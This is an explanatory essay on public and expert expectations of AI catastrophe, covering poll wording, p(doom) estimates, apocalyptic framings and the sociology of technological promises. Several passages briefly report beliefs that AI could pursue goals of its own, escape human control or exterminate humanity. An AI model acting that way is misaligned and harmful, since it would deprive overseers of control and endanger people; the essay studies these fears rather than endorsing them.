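# Why people expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, and whether broken promises explain it

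## What counts as expecting an AI catastrophe, and what counts as a broken promise

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to end in disaster for humanity. They range from occasional chatbot users to employees of the companies that build AI. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work, whether or not such systems exist yet.

Some explanations trace the fear of an AI catastrophe to disappointment. In these accounts, technology companies promised large benefits, and people who felt they received less stopped trusting the companies and came to see the technology as dangerous and then deadly. The main rival explanation is that people expect a catastrophe because they have encountered arguments and evidence for one. Testing either explanation requires first defining who counts as expecting a catastrophe and what counts as breaking a promise.

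### Catastrophe and the milder worries around it

A catastrophic expectation is the belief that advanced AI has at least a substantial chance of causing human extinction, permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilization. Researchers often state their own estimate of the probability of catastrophe as a number, called p(doom). The number means little without a specific outcome and time horizon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported an estimate with both, from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He put the odds of AI killing humanity in the next decade at over 10%. He thinks survival is more likely than not, but his estimate still counts as a catastrophic expectation because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is substantial.

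Many people who call AI dangerous do not expect a catastrophe. They fear harms that civilization could survive. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans who rate the risks of AI as high to explain why. One woman in her forties disliked what AI does to people. She feared that they would hand the struggle of learning over to machines, and wanted adults who remember life without AI to pass human qualities on to children. A man in his thirties worried about misuse: "AI can create misinformation a lot faster than people can." Some of Pew's respondents also feared for their jobs, according to a summary by New Space Economy (2025). A clearer example of that fear comes from Anthropic's interviews with users of its model. A market researcher had no doubt that AI improved their abilities, but still thought that "in the future AI may replace my work".

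Another of Pew's respondents, who wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI", is harder to classify. He expects a catastrophe if he meant that humans will permanently lose control of machines, but not if he meant that lawmakers will always lag behind scammers. Short survey answers often leave this unclear.

These attitudes differ in the size of the outcome people expect, whatever its cause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, sorts the risks into AI systems acting on goals of their own, people using AI for destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. The second and third are both forms of misuse. Someone who worries about misuse expects a catastrophe if they think terrorists will bring down civilization with AI's help, but not if they only expect better phishing emails.

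One person can also hold several of these attitudes. When Anthropic classified its interviews, it allowed more than one concern per conversation because people tended to voice several distinct worries. But Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to a computer scientist's comment on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

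### What "apocalyptic" adds

Critics often call the fear of AI apocalyptic. The word comes from the Greek for "revelation" and is best known from the biblical Book of Revelation, which foretells what must soon happen. The Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CDAMM) includes secular beliefs in its definition of apocalypticism, which covers the impending or possible destruction of the world and the destruction or radical transformation of the existing social order. By that definition nearly every expectation of catastrophe is apocalyptic, so the label adds no information about the fear of AI.

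The word "apocalyptic" is more useful in a narrower sense, for a catastrophic expectation that also foresees a near and decisive break in history, sometimes with a new order after it. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* summarises the work of Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, who writes of "apocalyptic AI", in which the present world soon ends in an absolute break and a perfected order replaces it. A group that expects this kind of ending and replacement is a millenarian movement, a term that comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation.

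*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds the whole millenarian plot in AI forecasts: a flawed present, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. The comparison is partly convincing, since the researcher who solves the problem of controlling AI just in time does resemble a saviour. But in the religious plot the upheaval leads to paradise, whereas in the best-known AI warning the catastrophe is extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy a utopia. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces the most influential activists to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to its summary of his view, a sufficiently intelligent machine exterminates humanity by default, but creates a permanent utopia if its makers align its goals with human goals on the first try.

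The forecasts are also less definite about dates, and less certain, than the pattern requires. *AI 2027* took its title from the year its authors thought most likely for human-level AI, but their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032, and they added a note saying so. Yudkowsky declines to give dates. Amodei thinks very powerful AI could be one or two years away or much further off, and says that nothing in his essay should convey "certainty or even likelihood". In Geraci's account, by contrast, believers see the transformation as the inevitable outcome of history.

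The nearest scholarly category is probably "avertive" apocalypticism, which CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) describes as the belief that the right human response can prevent the great catastrophe. People who warn about AI to get laws passed fit this category fairly well. But Landau-Taylor observes that activists, journalists and novelists drop the careful conditions when they retell a scenario, so their readers can come away with a stronger, apocalyptic expectation that the forecaster never held.

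### Promises and what came of them

In the disappointment account, a promise is a public statement by a company or its leaders that a technology will benefit people. Delivery is the benefit people get. It differs from capability, which is what a system can do. Amodei says AI now writes much of the code at Anthropic, but a nurse's working day may not have changed. The promise gap is the difference a person perceives between the benefits others said a technology would bring and the benefits it has brought. Two people with the same software can therefore have very different gaps. The gap can also widen while the product stays the same, if an executive makes a bolder claim.

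People call a promise broken in at least four situations, and the differences affect what they might go on to fear.

A promise can fail, which is easiest to establish when it came with a date. According to CDAMM, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would match the brain's processing power and the line between people and machines would have blurred. This was more a forecast than a pledge, but in 2019 the line was still clear.

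A promise can be late without being broken. People who talk about AI curing cancer usually give no deadline, and in August 2026 Amodei admitted that AI companies had not "yet" delivered on their big promises (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A patient who is waiting may see no difference between a late promise and a failed one. The difference matters a lot to whether broken promises explain the fear of AI, because a company can still keep a late promise, and if disappointment drives the fear, keeping it should calm people down.

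A company's technology may also work exactly as advertised but deliver the promised benefits to other people. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complains that the benefits of AI flow up to billionaires while communities absorb the costs (Branch, 2026). According to The Star (2026), earlier booms such as the California gold rush of 1849 and the dot-com bubble at least offered the public an illusion of taking part.

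Finally, people can feel let down over a promise that nobody made. Graeber (2012), in *Of flying cars and the declining rate of profit*, describes the disappointment of those who were children between the fifties and the eighties and grew up with assumptions about what adult life would look like. No one quite stated these assumptions as a promise, so although the disappointment is real, researchers have no original statement to compare with the result.

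Some hostility falls outside all four. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses new polling which suggests that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's picture of an AI utopia attractive to begin with. Someone who feels that way would not welcome the promise being kept in full, so a promise gap cannot explain their dislike.

### The broken-promise explanation as a chain

The explanation has five steps, in order: a promise, a perceived shortfall, distrust, higher perceived danger, and the expectation of catastrophe. The first three make up Branch's argument that years of broken promises have worn away the public's trust. Each step needs its own evidence, and different findings would count against each.

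1. Companies made promises and people took them in. It would count against this link if people who never heard the promises, or never believed them, expected catastrophe just as often.
2. People feel that they have received less than they had come to expect. Social scientists call this relative deprivation, and it can afflict people who are well off in absolute terms. It would count against the link if people who are pleased with AI feared catastrophe as much as people who are not.
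3. The shortfall makes people distrust the companies. It would count against this if the distrust came first, since someone who already distrusts a company may belittle whatever it delivers. The disappointment would then be a result of the distrust.
4. Distrust makes the technology seem more dangerous. Psychologists offer one possible mechanism in the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risk and benefit from a single overall feeling. It would count against the link if distrustful people mostly concluded that AI was feeble and oversold.
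5. The sense of danger grows into an expectation of catastrophe. It would count against this if the extra danger that people perceive stopped at jobs, scams and false information.

One finding seems to count against the perceived shortfall as an explanation. In a survey of Americans, Anthropic found more fear of job loss among those who use AI least, and people who hardly use AI have had little chance to be disappointed by it. This evidence is weak, because some of them may have given up on AI after it disappointed them, others may have judged the shortfall from the news, and job loss is far less severe than extinction.

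The step from distrusting AI to thinking it dangerous looks the most doubtful. People usually conclude that a disappointing product is useless, which makes it seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. To expect one, a disappointed person has to believe that AI is powerful and that its power serves other people, or nobody. A promise kept for other people can leave that impression, but one that failed because the technology did not work should suggest that AI is weak. If the explanation holds at all, it probably holds better for Branch's kind of grievance than for Kurzweil's missed date.

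The correlation between the two ends of a chain also shrinks quickly as links are added. Suppose that neighbouring links correlate at 0.5, which would be strong for survey data, and that the two ends are connected only through the chain. The correlation between the promise and the expectation of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06, which would be barely distinguishable from zero in a poll of a thousand people. A much stronger correlation would suggest some other connection, such as a general gloominess that affects every answer. A poll taken at one moment also cannot show which attitude came first, so researchers need to follow the same people over time or run experiments to find out.

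### The public and the builders

The chain may fit one group of believers and not another. Axios sketches two typical figures. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to draft emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, worries a little about their job, and does not understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches systems beat even optimistic benchmarks all day and spends the evenings discussing with friends whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. These are journalists' composites, not data, but they show the difficulty, because the person who experiences the promise gap is not the one who expects catastrophe.

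People at the leading companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. They are alarmed by progress that exceeded their expectations, so the broken-promise explanation doesn't fit them, because it requires people to think AI has fallen short. Some of them do distrust the companies. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, but he was accusing them of recklessness with a technology he considered powerful. The broken-promise explanation is therefore best read as a claim about the general public. People who study AI from outside the companies belong with the builders for most purposes, since they also engage directly with the technical arguments, though they see less of what is coming.

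The two populations rarely meet in daily life. Teslo recounts an interview in which an Anthropic researcher predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable, agreed that people should be angry with him, and added that he lived in a bubble and would not meet them. But insiders' warnings easily reach the public. If a member of the public fears extinction because an insider warned of it, a survey might still find that the person is disappointed with AI, even though the disappointment did not cause the fear.

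### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by its origin. Proof that disappointment causes fear of AI would therefore not settle how dangerous AI is.

Thelot makes this mistake. Thelot finds similarities between AI warnings and older prophecies, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But whether engineers can control a very capable system depends on the system and the engineers, not on whether the warnings resemble older prophecies. Landau-Taylor is at least as sceptical of AI doom, but his objection, right or wrong, is to the forecast itself. In Palladium he argues that modern societies have a standing appetite for stories of technological ruin, but grants that each prediction still needs judging on its own reasoning.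 He then attacks that reasoning, chiefly the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

The fallacy also works in the other direction, since an insider's fear may come from years of close technical work and still be mistaken. But the origins of a fear can change how much evidence the number of people who share it provides. If disappointment explained all of the public's fear, the number of frightened people would not be evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

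## How expectations of an AI catastrophe are measured

Researchers measure expectations of an AI catastrophe with opinion polls, probability estimates and psychological scales. Polls are the main evidence about the general public, the group that the broken-promise explanation fits best. Probability estimates come mostly from AI researchers and forecasters. Psychological scales are rarer, but they can measure separately beliefs that a single poll question combines, such as dreading the end of the world and looking forward to it.

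### Seven polls, seven questions

Between August 2025 and September 2026, pollsters put the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity at between 16% and 73%. YouGov (2025), which polls its own online panel, got the lowest figure when it let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll got the highest when it asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

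The other results fall in between. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the answers to a YouGov poll for Yahoo News. In early 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general, and a month later it asked about AI by name (YouGov, 2026). Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) presents a survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Politico poll that the London firm Public First conducted days after Anthropic's head of alignment science published his estimate.

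| Dates | Sample | Question | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which causes of human extinction are the most likely? (up to three) | 16% picked robots or AI | YouGov |
| 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | Android Central |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned | YouGov |
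| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% somewhat or very concerned | YouGov |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate | The Express Tribune |
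| Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Pollsters who gave a margin of error put it between two and four points, so random sampling error explains very little of the spread.

None of these questions quite matches the definition of a catastrophic expectation, which covers more than extinction. Politico's scale probably comes closest. On it, 17% of people called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" and 20% called the risk "significant", or 37% in total. Another 26% called the risk moderate, but it's hard to know what they meant. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% might call that moderate because the stakes are so high.

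The Argument's question is stricter than the definition, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is substantial but doesn't make extinction likely. Its 27% should therefore be an underestimate, although some people agree with almost anything a pollster says, which pushes the figure up. A single estimate from the two polls would be too precise, but between a quarter and two-fifths of American adults seems plausible for extinction alone. Including people who expect humans to lose control of AI but survive would raise that range. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity.

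### How the wording moves the result

The mildest questions ask only what AI could do. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Anyone who thinks this is possible should logically say yes. In April 2023, when YouGov offered "impossible" as an answer to a question about AI ending humanity, only 10% chose it. A "could" question can therefore produce a figure near 90% even if few people expect a catastrophe. Quinnipiac's wording includes both "could" and "potentially", and humanity could also face a threat to its survival without dying out.

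"Likely" is a stronger word, but pollsters usually count "somewhat likely" as likely and attach no number to it. Small changes in how the outcome is described also seem to affect results. The Yahoo poll and The Argument's poll both asked about likelihood, but their results were 26 points apart. Part of the difference may come from the samples. Registered voters tend to be older than other adults, and in April 2023 YouGov found that only 30% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 60% of those under 30. But "destroy humanity" is also looser than "go extinct". The woman who told Pew that she disliked what AI does to people might agree that AI will destroy humanity without expecting anyone to die.

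"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret, because it mixes how probable an outcome seems with how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be very concerned, and someone who thinks it likely can be resigned to it. For AI, the two wordings gave similar results in April 2023, when 46% of people were concerned and 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely. But 62% thought an act of God was likely to wipe out humanity, while 42% were concerned about it, presumably because many religious people expect such an end and don't think it would be bad.

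Some poll questions include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that such AI would significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects the safeguards to work can agree with that, and significant harm includes harms far smaller than extinction.

Naming a cause also raises concern. In an April 2023 questionnaire, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% of people were concerned. More people then said they were concerned about AI ending it, and the same was true of several other specific causes. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a broader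 one that includes it. A named cause gives people a story to imagine. The two YouGov polls of early 2026 show the same pattern, with 45% concerned about AI and 41% about "a technology", but the margin of error on that difference is about five points, so it could be chance.

The effect reverses when respondents have to choose among causes. In August 2025, YouGov's respondents could pick only three, and AI came fifth with 16%, far behind nuclear war. Two months later, Yahoo's respondents could call AI likely to destroy humanity without ruling anything else out, and 53% did. A person can consistently leave AI out of their three choices and still call it likely to destroy humanity. The 16% is a better guide to which dangers people think of first, and the 53% to which they will accept when someone suggests them.

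Answers also depend on the period a question covers, but most polls about AI give no deadline or say only "someday". In YouGov's 2023 polling on extinction from any cause, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. The period is a hundred times longer but the share is less than three times larger, which suggests that most people are not calculating from a yearly risk. They may be reporting a general sense of whether things will turn out badly.

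Offering a "not sure" option also lowers the headline figure. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% chose it. Excluding them raises the share concerned about AI ending the human race from 45% to about 54%. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% of respondents in the Politico poll saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave no rating. Among those who gave one, 74% saw at least a moderate risk, almost exactly Quinnipiac's result.

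Changing a question's wording does not always change the answers much. Critics of YouGov's first poll on extinction, in April 2023, pointed out that it mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about the end of the human race. YouGov ran a second poll without that warning, added an option to call the outcome impossible, and again found 46% concerned. It also randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause in AI development: one with no arguments, one that cited the fears of technology leaders, and one that also cited their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. In the first poll, shortly after those leaders published an open letter calling for a pause, 69% had supported one when asked the version citing their fears. Support on that version therefore fell eight points within weeks, while the largest difference between the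 three versions was four points.

### People who agree with everything

Acquiescence, or agreement bias, is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The Yahoo poll gives some reason to suspect it. 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. These figures add to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a machine might escape control without being cleverer than people, but it would be odd if a quarter of the public had that scenario in mind.

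When YouGov gave Americans a list of threats in 2023, a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. When it limited people to three causes in 2025, only 2% picked aliens. Some of that quarter may really worry about aliens, but it seems safer to treat the figure as a rough estimate of how much concern a pollster can get for nearly any catastrophe by asking about it directly.

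Suppose a researcher tests the broken-promise explanation by asking people whether they agree that technology companies have broken their promises and whether they agree that AI will destroy humanity. People who agree with every statement will say yes to both, so the answers will correlate even if disappointment has never caused anyone's fear. General gloominess has the same effect. In 2023, 10% of people were concerned about all nine causes of extinction on YouGov's list, and 17% were concerned about none. A good test would word half the statements in the opposite direction, or make people choose between two opposing views.

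Agreement bias cannot explain every pair of answers that seem to conflict, though. In the Yahoo poll, 60% thought AI likely to help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. At least 13% must therefore have thought AI likely both to help solve such problems and to destroy humanity. These beliefs are consistent, because a sufficiently capable system might do the first and then the second. People who believe this do not expect AI to fall short of its promises.

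### An invented population

A hypothetical example shows how much of the spread between polls could come from wording alone. Suppose 100 people each have a fixed private estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Assume that those with estimates above zero agree that AI "could" do so, those at 5% or higher call the risk "moderate", and only those above 50% call the outcome "likely".

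| Private probability | People | AI could wipe out humanity | At least a moderate risk | Likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | No | No | No |
| 1% | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| 5% | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20% | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 40% | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70% | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total saying yes | 100 | 80 | 55 | 8 |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that 80% of these people think AI could end humanity or that 8% think it will, because both figures describe the same opinions.

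If agreement bias leads one in five of the people whose true answer is no to say yes instead, the totals become 84, 64 and 26. The bias hardly affects the "could" question, because few people would have said no to it, but it more than triples the number who call extinction likely. Agreement bias proportionally inflates estimates of rare beliefs the most, and confident expectation of doom may be one of them.

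Those totals are not far from the real results of Quinnipiac (73%), Politico (63%) and The Argument (27%). To get near Yahoo's 53%, one has to assume that people start calling something "somewhat likely" at 20%, which would bring the invented population to 48%. So polls with very different results need not contradict each other. The fit doesn't show that Americans really hold these probabilities, because many other distributions would fit about as well, and a lot of people probably have no number in mind until asked.

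### Whether the fear has grown

Because wording matters so much, only questions repeated in the same words can show a trend. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that the public's belief in extinction rose in September 2026, after the warnings from inside Anthropic, and cites the Politico poll. The comparison is with Yahoo's 53% a year earlier. But Yahoo asked how likely the destruction of humanity was, while Politico asked how big the risk was, and the invented population shows that such a change in wording could easily add ten points. So although the warnings may well have frightened people, these two polls cannot show it.

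Since 2023, YouGov has asked in nearly the same words how concerned people are about AI ending the human race. In April of that year 46% were concerned, and in November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults, 43% were. At the end of 2024 a survey of 1,110 adults, summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36% concerned. By spring 2026 YouGov's figure was 45%. Concern was about as high as it had been three years earlier, although AI systems had improved enormously and companies had had three more years to keep or break their promises.

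The total has stayed steady, but liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Disappointing products or better arguments don't obviously explain why only one side changed, because liberals and conservatives use the same chatbots and can read the same warnings. People may be taking cues from politicians they trust, and President Trump has dismissed the danger. But voters are less divided than the politicians. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024.

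### Probability estimates

Asking people for a numerical probability avoids the ambiguity of words like "likely". Researchers have mostly asked experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey ran in autumn 2023, before most of the progress that now alarms people inside AI companies, so its results are best treated as a record of opinion at that time. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

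The mean and the median are both correct summaries of the same answers, but a few high estimates can make the mean much higher than the median. Suppose ten people gave these estimates: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 40% and 90%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 16.4%. The two highest estimates account for 130 of the 164 points in that sum. If the highest estimate fell from 90% to 50%, the mean would fall to 12.4%, but the median would still be 5%.

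The median better describes a typical researcher's view. The mean is more useful for pooling everyone's judgment with equal weight, because it takes into account the possibility that the worried minority is right. When journalists report only the mean, the field sounds more frightened than its typical member is. Reporting only the median hides the fact that some researchers think the odds are very bad.

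The wording of a question affects experts' answers as well as the public's. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI systems. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the broader question covers every case the narrower one does. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the pattern closely resembles YouGov's finding that naming a cause raises concern. It suggests that many of these researchers had no settled estimate.

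Skilled forecasters think extinction from AI is much less likely than AI specialists do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events over a year or two, argue about threats to humanity for several months. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The months of argument did little to narrow the gap. These estimates are old, and a good record on short-range questions may not carry over to unprecedented events eighty years away.

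None of these estimates can be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Human extinction can happen at most once, so there is no similar series of outcomes to compare with the estimates. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it survives the century, forecasters who said 0.38% and 10% can both claim to have been right.

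The numbers are still informative in some ways. They can be tested for consistency, as the narrower question of Grace and colleagues showed. Forecasters can also attach nearer-term predictions to their estimates, such as when AI will do most AI research, and lose credibility if those fail. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see, since two people who both call the risk "serious" may give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. Nobody can verify an estimate, but that matters little for studying where the fear comes from, because a p(doom) is data about the person who gives it. It matters more whether the same person would give roughly the same answer next month.

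Estimates also need to cover the same period to be comparable. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk at over 10% within a decade, while Grace and colleagues set no deadline for their 5% figure. If a risk of 10% per decade continued for a century, the total would be about 65%, so his view is much further from that of the typical researcher in 2023 than the difference between 10% and 5%.

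### Psychological scales

A scale combines answers to many questions into one score, so misreading a single question matters less. Researchers usually test many questions on pilot samples and drop those that people misunderstand. They then use factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, to check that the remaining questions measure what they are supposed to.

Billet and colleagues built a scale of this kind for beliefs about the end of the world. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in total and a main study with 1,409. The scale has five dimensions: how near the end seems, whether humans will cause it, whether God or other supernatural forces will cause it, how much control people feel they have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

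The dimensions are useful because they separate people whom a poll would count together. Someone who fears extinction from AI would presumably score high on nearness and human causes, and would expect the end to be bad. Someone who expects a technological paradise to follow would give the same answers about nearness and cause, but would expect a good outcome. An evangelical Christian who awaits the Second Coming might share that optimism but not attribute the end to humans. The scale can therefore distinguish a catastrophic expectation from an apocalyptic one, which no poll on AI has done.

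Billet and colleagues found that these beliefs were related to how people judged global risks and what they thought should be done about them. People who believed humans would cause the end of the world saw greater risks and were more willing to support drastic action, whereas those who believed in divine causes tended to support prevention less. It is unclear which causes which, since someone who already worries about pandemics and war may conclude that the end is near. The scale also concerns the end of the world in general, so a person can score high without having thought about AI.

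Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological studies and online tools, instead measured worry about AI alone. Its technical report, by Travis M., describes a study of 16 separate concerns, using American data from October 2025. The study aimed partly to find out which kinds of people worry most, but a statistical model based on demographic information explained only 8% of the variance in concern scores. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits with more than a negligible effect, and both effects were small.

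Political views had no significant effect on the overall score, which seems to conflict with the split YouGov found between liberals and conservatives. The most likely reason is that the studies measured different things. The overall score combines 16 concerns, so it can be similar across parties even if they differ on one concern, such as extinction. The YouGov article was also published in 2026, so the gap may have widened after October 2025.

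Eight percent of the variance explained is small, but the chain from a broken promise to the expectation of catastrophe would explain only about 0.4%, even if its links were strong. A single poll question with four possible answers would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

### Whether people act on it

Few voters treat AI as a top political issue, even though more than a quarter think it will probably drive humanity to extinction. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

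These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought human extinction likely and gave AI priority. That is roughly 7% of the 27% who thought extinction likely. Among the other voters, about 4 in 73, or between 5% and 6%, gave AI priority. The numbers are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but voters who expect extinction seem hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

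Jain thinks this is because the danger remains theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. If he is right, AI could quickly become a higher priority. Alternatively, many respondents may never have seriously held the belief and expressed it only because a pollster asked. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for what would happen after an accident.

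SmarterArticles argues that belief in the danger has not turned into action. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a very small crowd for a danger that so many people say they take seriously. The essay's other main piece of evidence, that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of American worries, is weaker because people could not choose an answer that Gallup had not offered them.

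Protest is also a demanding test, because one extra marcher makes almost no difference to whether AI destroys humanity, and many people who sincerely worry about other large dangers never march either. Answers about policy suggest that the fear is at least partly sincere. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause its development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Respondents give up nothing by stating this preference, and slowing down is a mild remedy that would make more sense to someone who thinks the risk is moderate than to someone who expects extinction.

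Saving for retirement looks like a better test, because it involves a person's own money and does not depend on anyone else joining in. It is informative mainly about people who think catastrophe is very likely. Someone certain that the world will end in five years has no reason to pay into a pension. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, however, is about 1% a year, which is close to the risk of death for an American man in his late fifties, and men of that age do save. Finding that people with a p(doom) of 10% save normally would therefore reveal almost nothing about their sincerity. At a 50% chance over ten years, the annual risk would be nearly 7%, and a thirty-year pension would start to look like a poor investment.

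There are a few signs that insiders are acting on their expectations at some personal sacrifice. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. He had given up his own job. These are anecdotes about a small group with unusually high salaries, but the evidence on the public doesn't include this kind of behaviour.

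Whether people use AI is a poor test of whether they sincerely fear extinction, since one person giving up a chatbot would not make extinction noticeably less likely. It is a better test of whether disappointment drives the fear. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. MarketingProfs' figures from late 2024 show a similar pattern, with concern at 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. This is the opposite of the pattern Anthropic found for fear of losing one's job.

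Frequent users are not obviously disappointed, either. SmarterArticles notes that 85% of people in the Yahoo poll who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But people can like a chatbot and still resent that the larger promises have not come true, and the users of early 2023 were an unusual group. Young people were much more worried about extinction in general, and probably more likely to try new software, so age may explain part of the difference in concern between users and non-users. People who never used AI were also less concerned about several other causes of extinction, which suggests that the two groups differ in more than their experience of AI. A pollster who wanted to find out whether disappointment contributes would have to ask the same people what they had expected AI to do for them, what it had done, and what they thought it would do to humanity.

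## What AI companies promised and what people have received

In polls about extinction, pollsters have not asked people what they expected AI to do for them. But the companies' promises are on record, and by late 2026 researchers had measured some of the results.

### How a technological promise works

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises and forecasts about a technology attract money, people and attention, and of what happens when they fail. It developed in Europe in the 1990s and had its name by 2006, when Borup, Brown and colleagues published a journal editorial about it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Its researchers study how predictions affect the present rather than trying to predict the future themselves. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this change as looking at the future instead of into it.

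A new technology needs promises because it has no proven use yet and still costs money to develop. Joly writes in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise has to be legitimate and credible. It gains legitimacy by addressing an urgent problem, such as hunger or disease, and credibility from the record of the person making it and the support of specialists. Promoters also like to present progress as following a law, such as Moore's law about computer chips, which makes the technology look unstoppable. Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise observe that promises make a new technology seem necessary.

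People who believe a promise about the future make investments that help bring that future about, which is what sociologists mean when they call expectations "performative" (Nerlich, 2017). If a government funds a laboratory because of a forecast, the laboratory's engineers have to produce what the forecast described. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises become requirements in this way.

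Engineers eventually have to show a result, but Audétat (2022) notes in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that it can be far from the original promise, as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. Promoters compete for attention as well as money, so the next promise is often larger. Almost nobody has to answer for the old promise, except in rare cases of fraud such as Theranos, whose managers were convicted. Joly thinks the "hype cycle" makes this worse by presenting disappointment as a natural phase for which nobody is to blame. The hype cycle is a consultancy's chart on which every technology passes through inflated hopes and disillusionment before it recovers.

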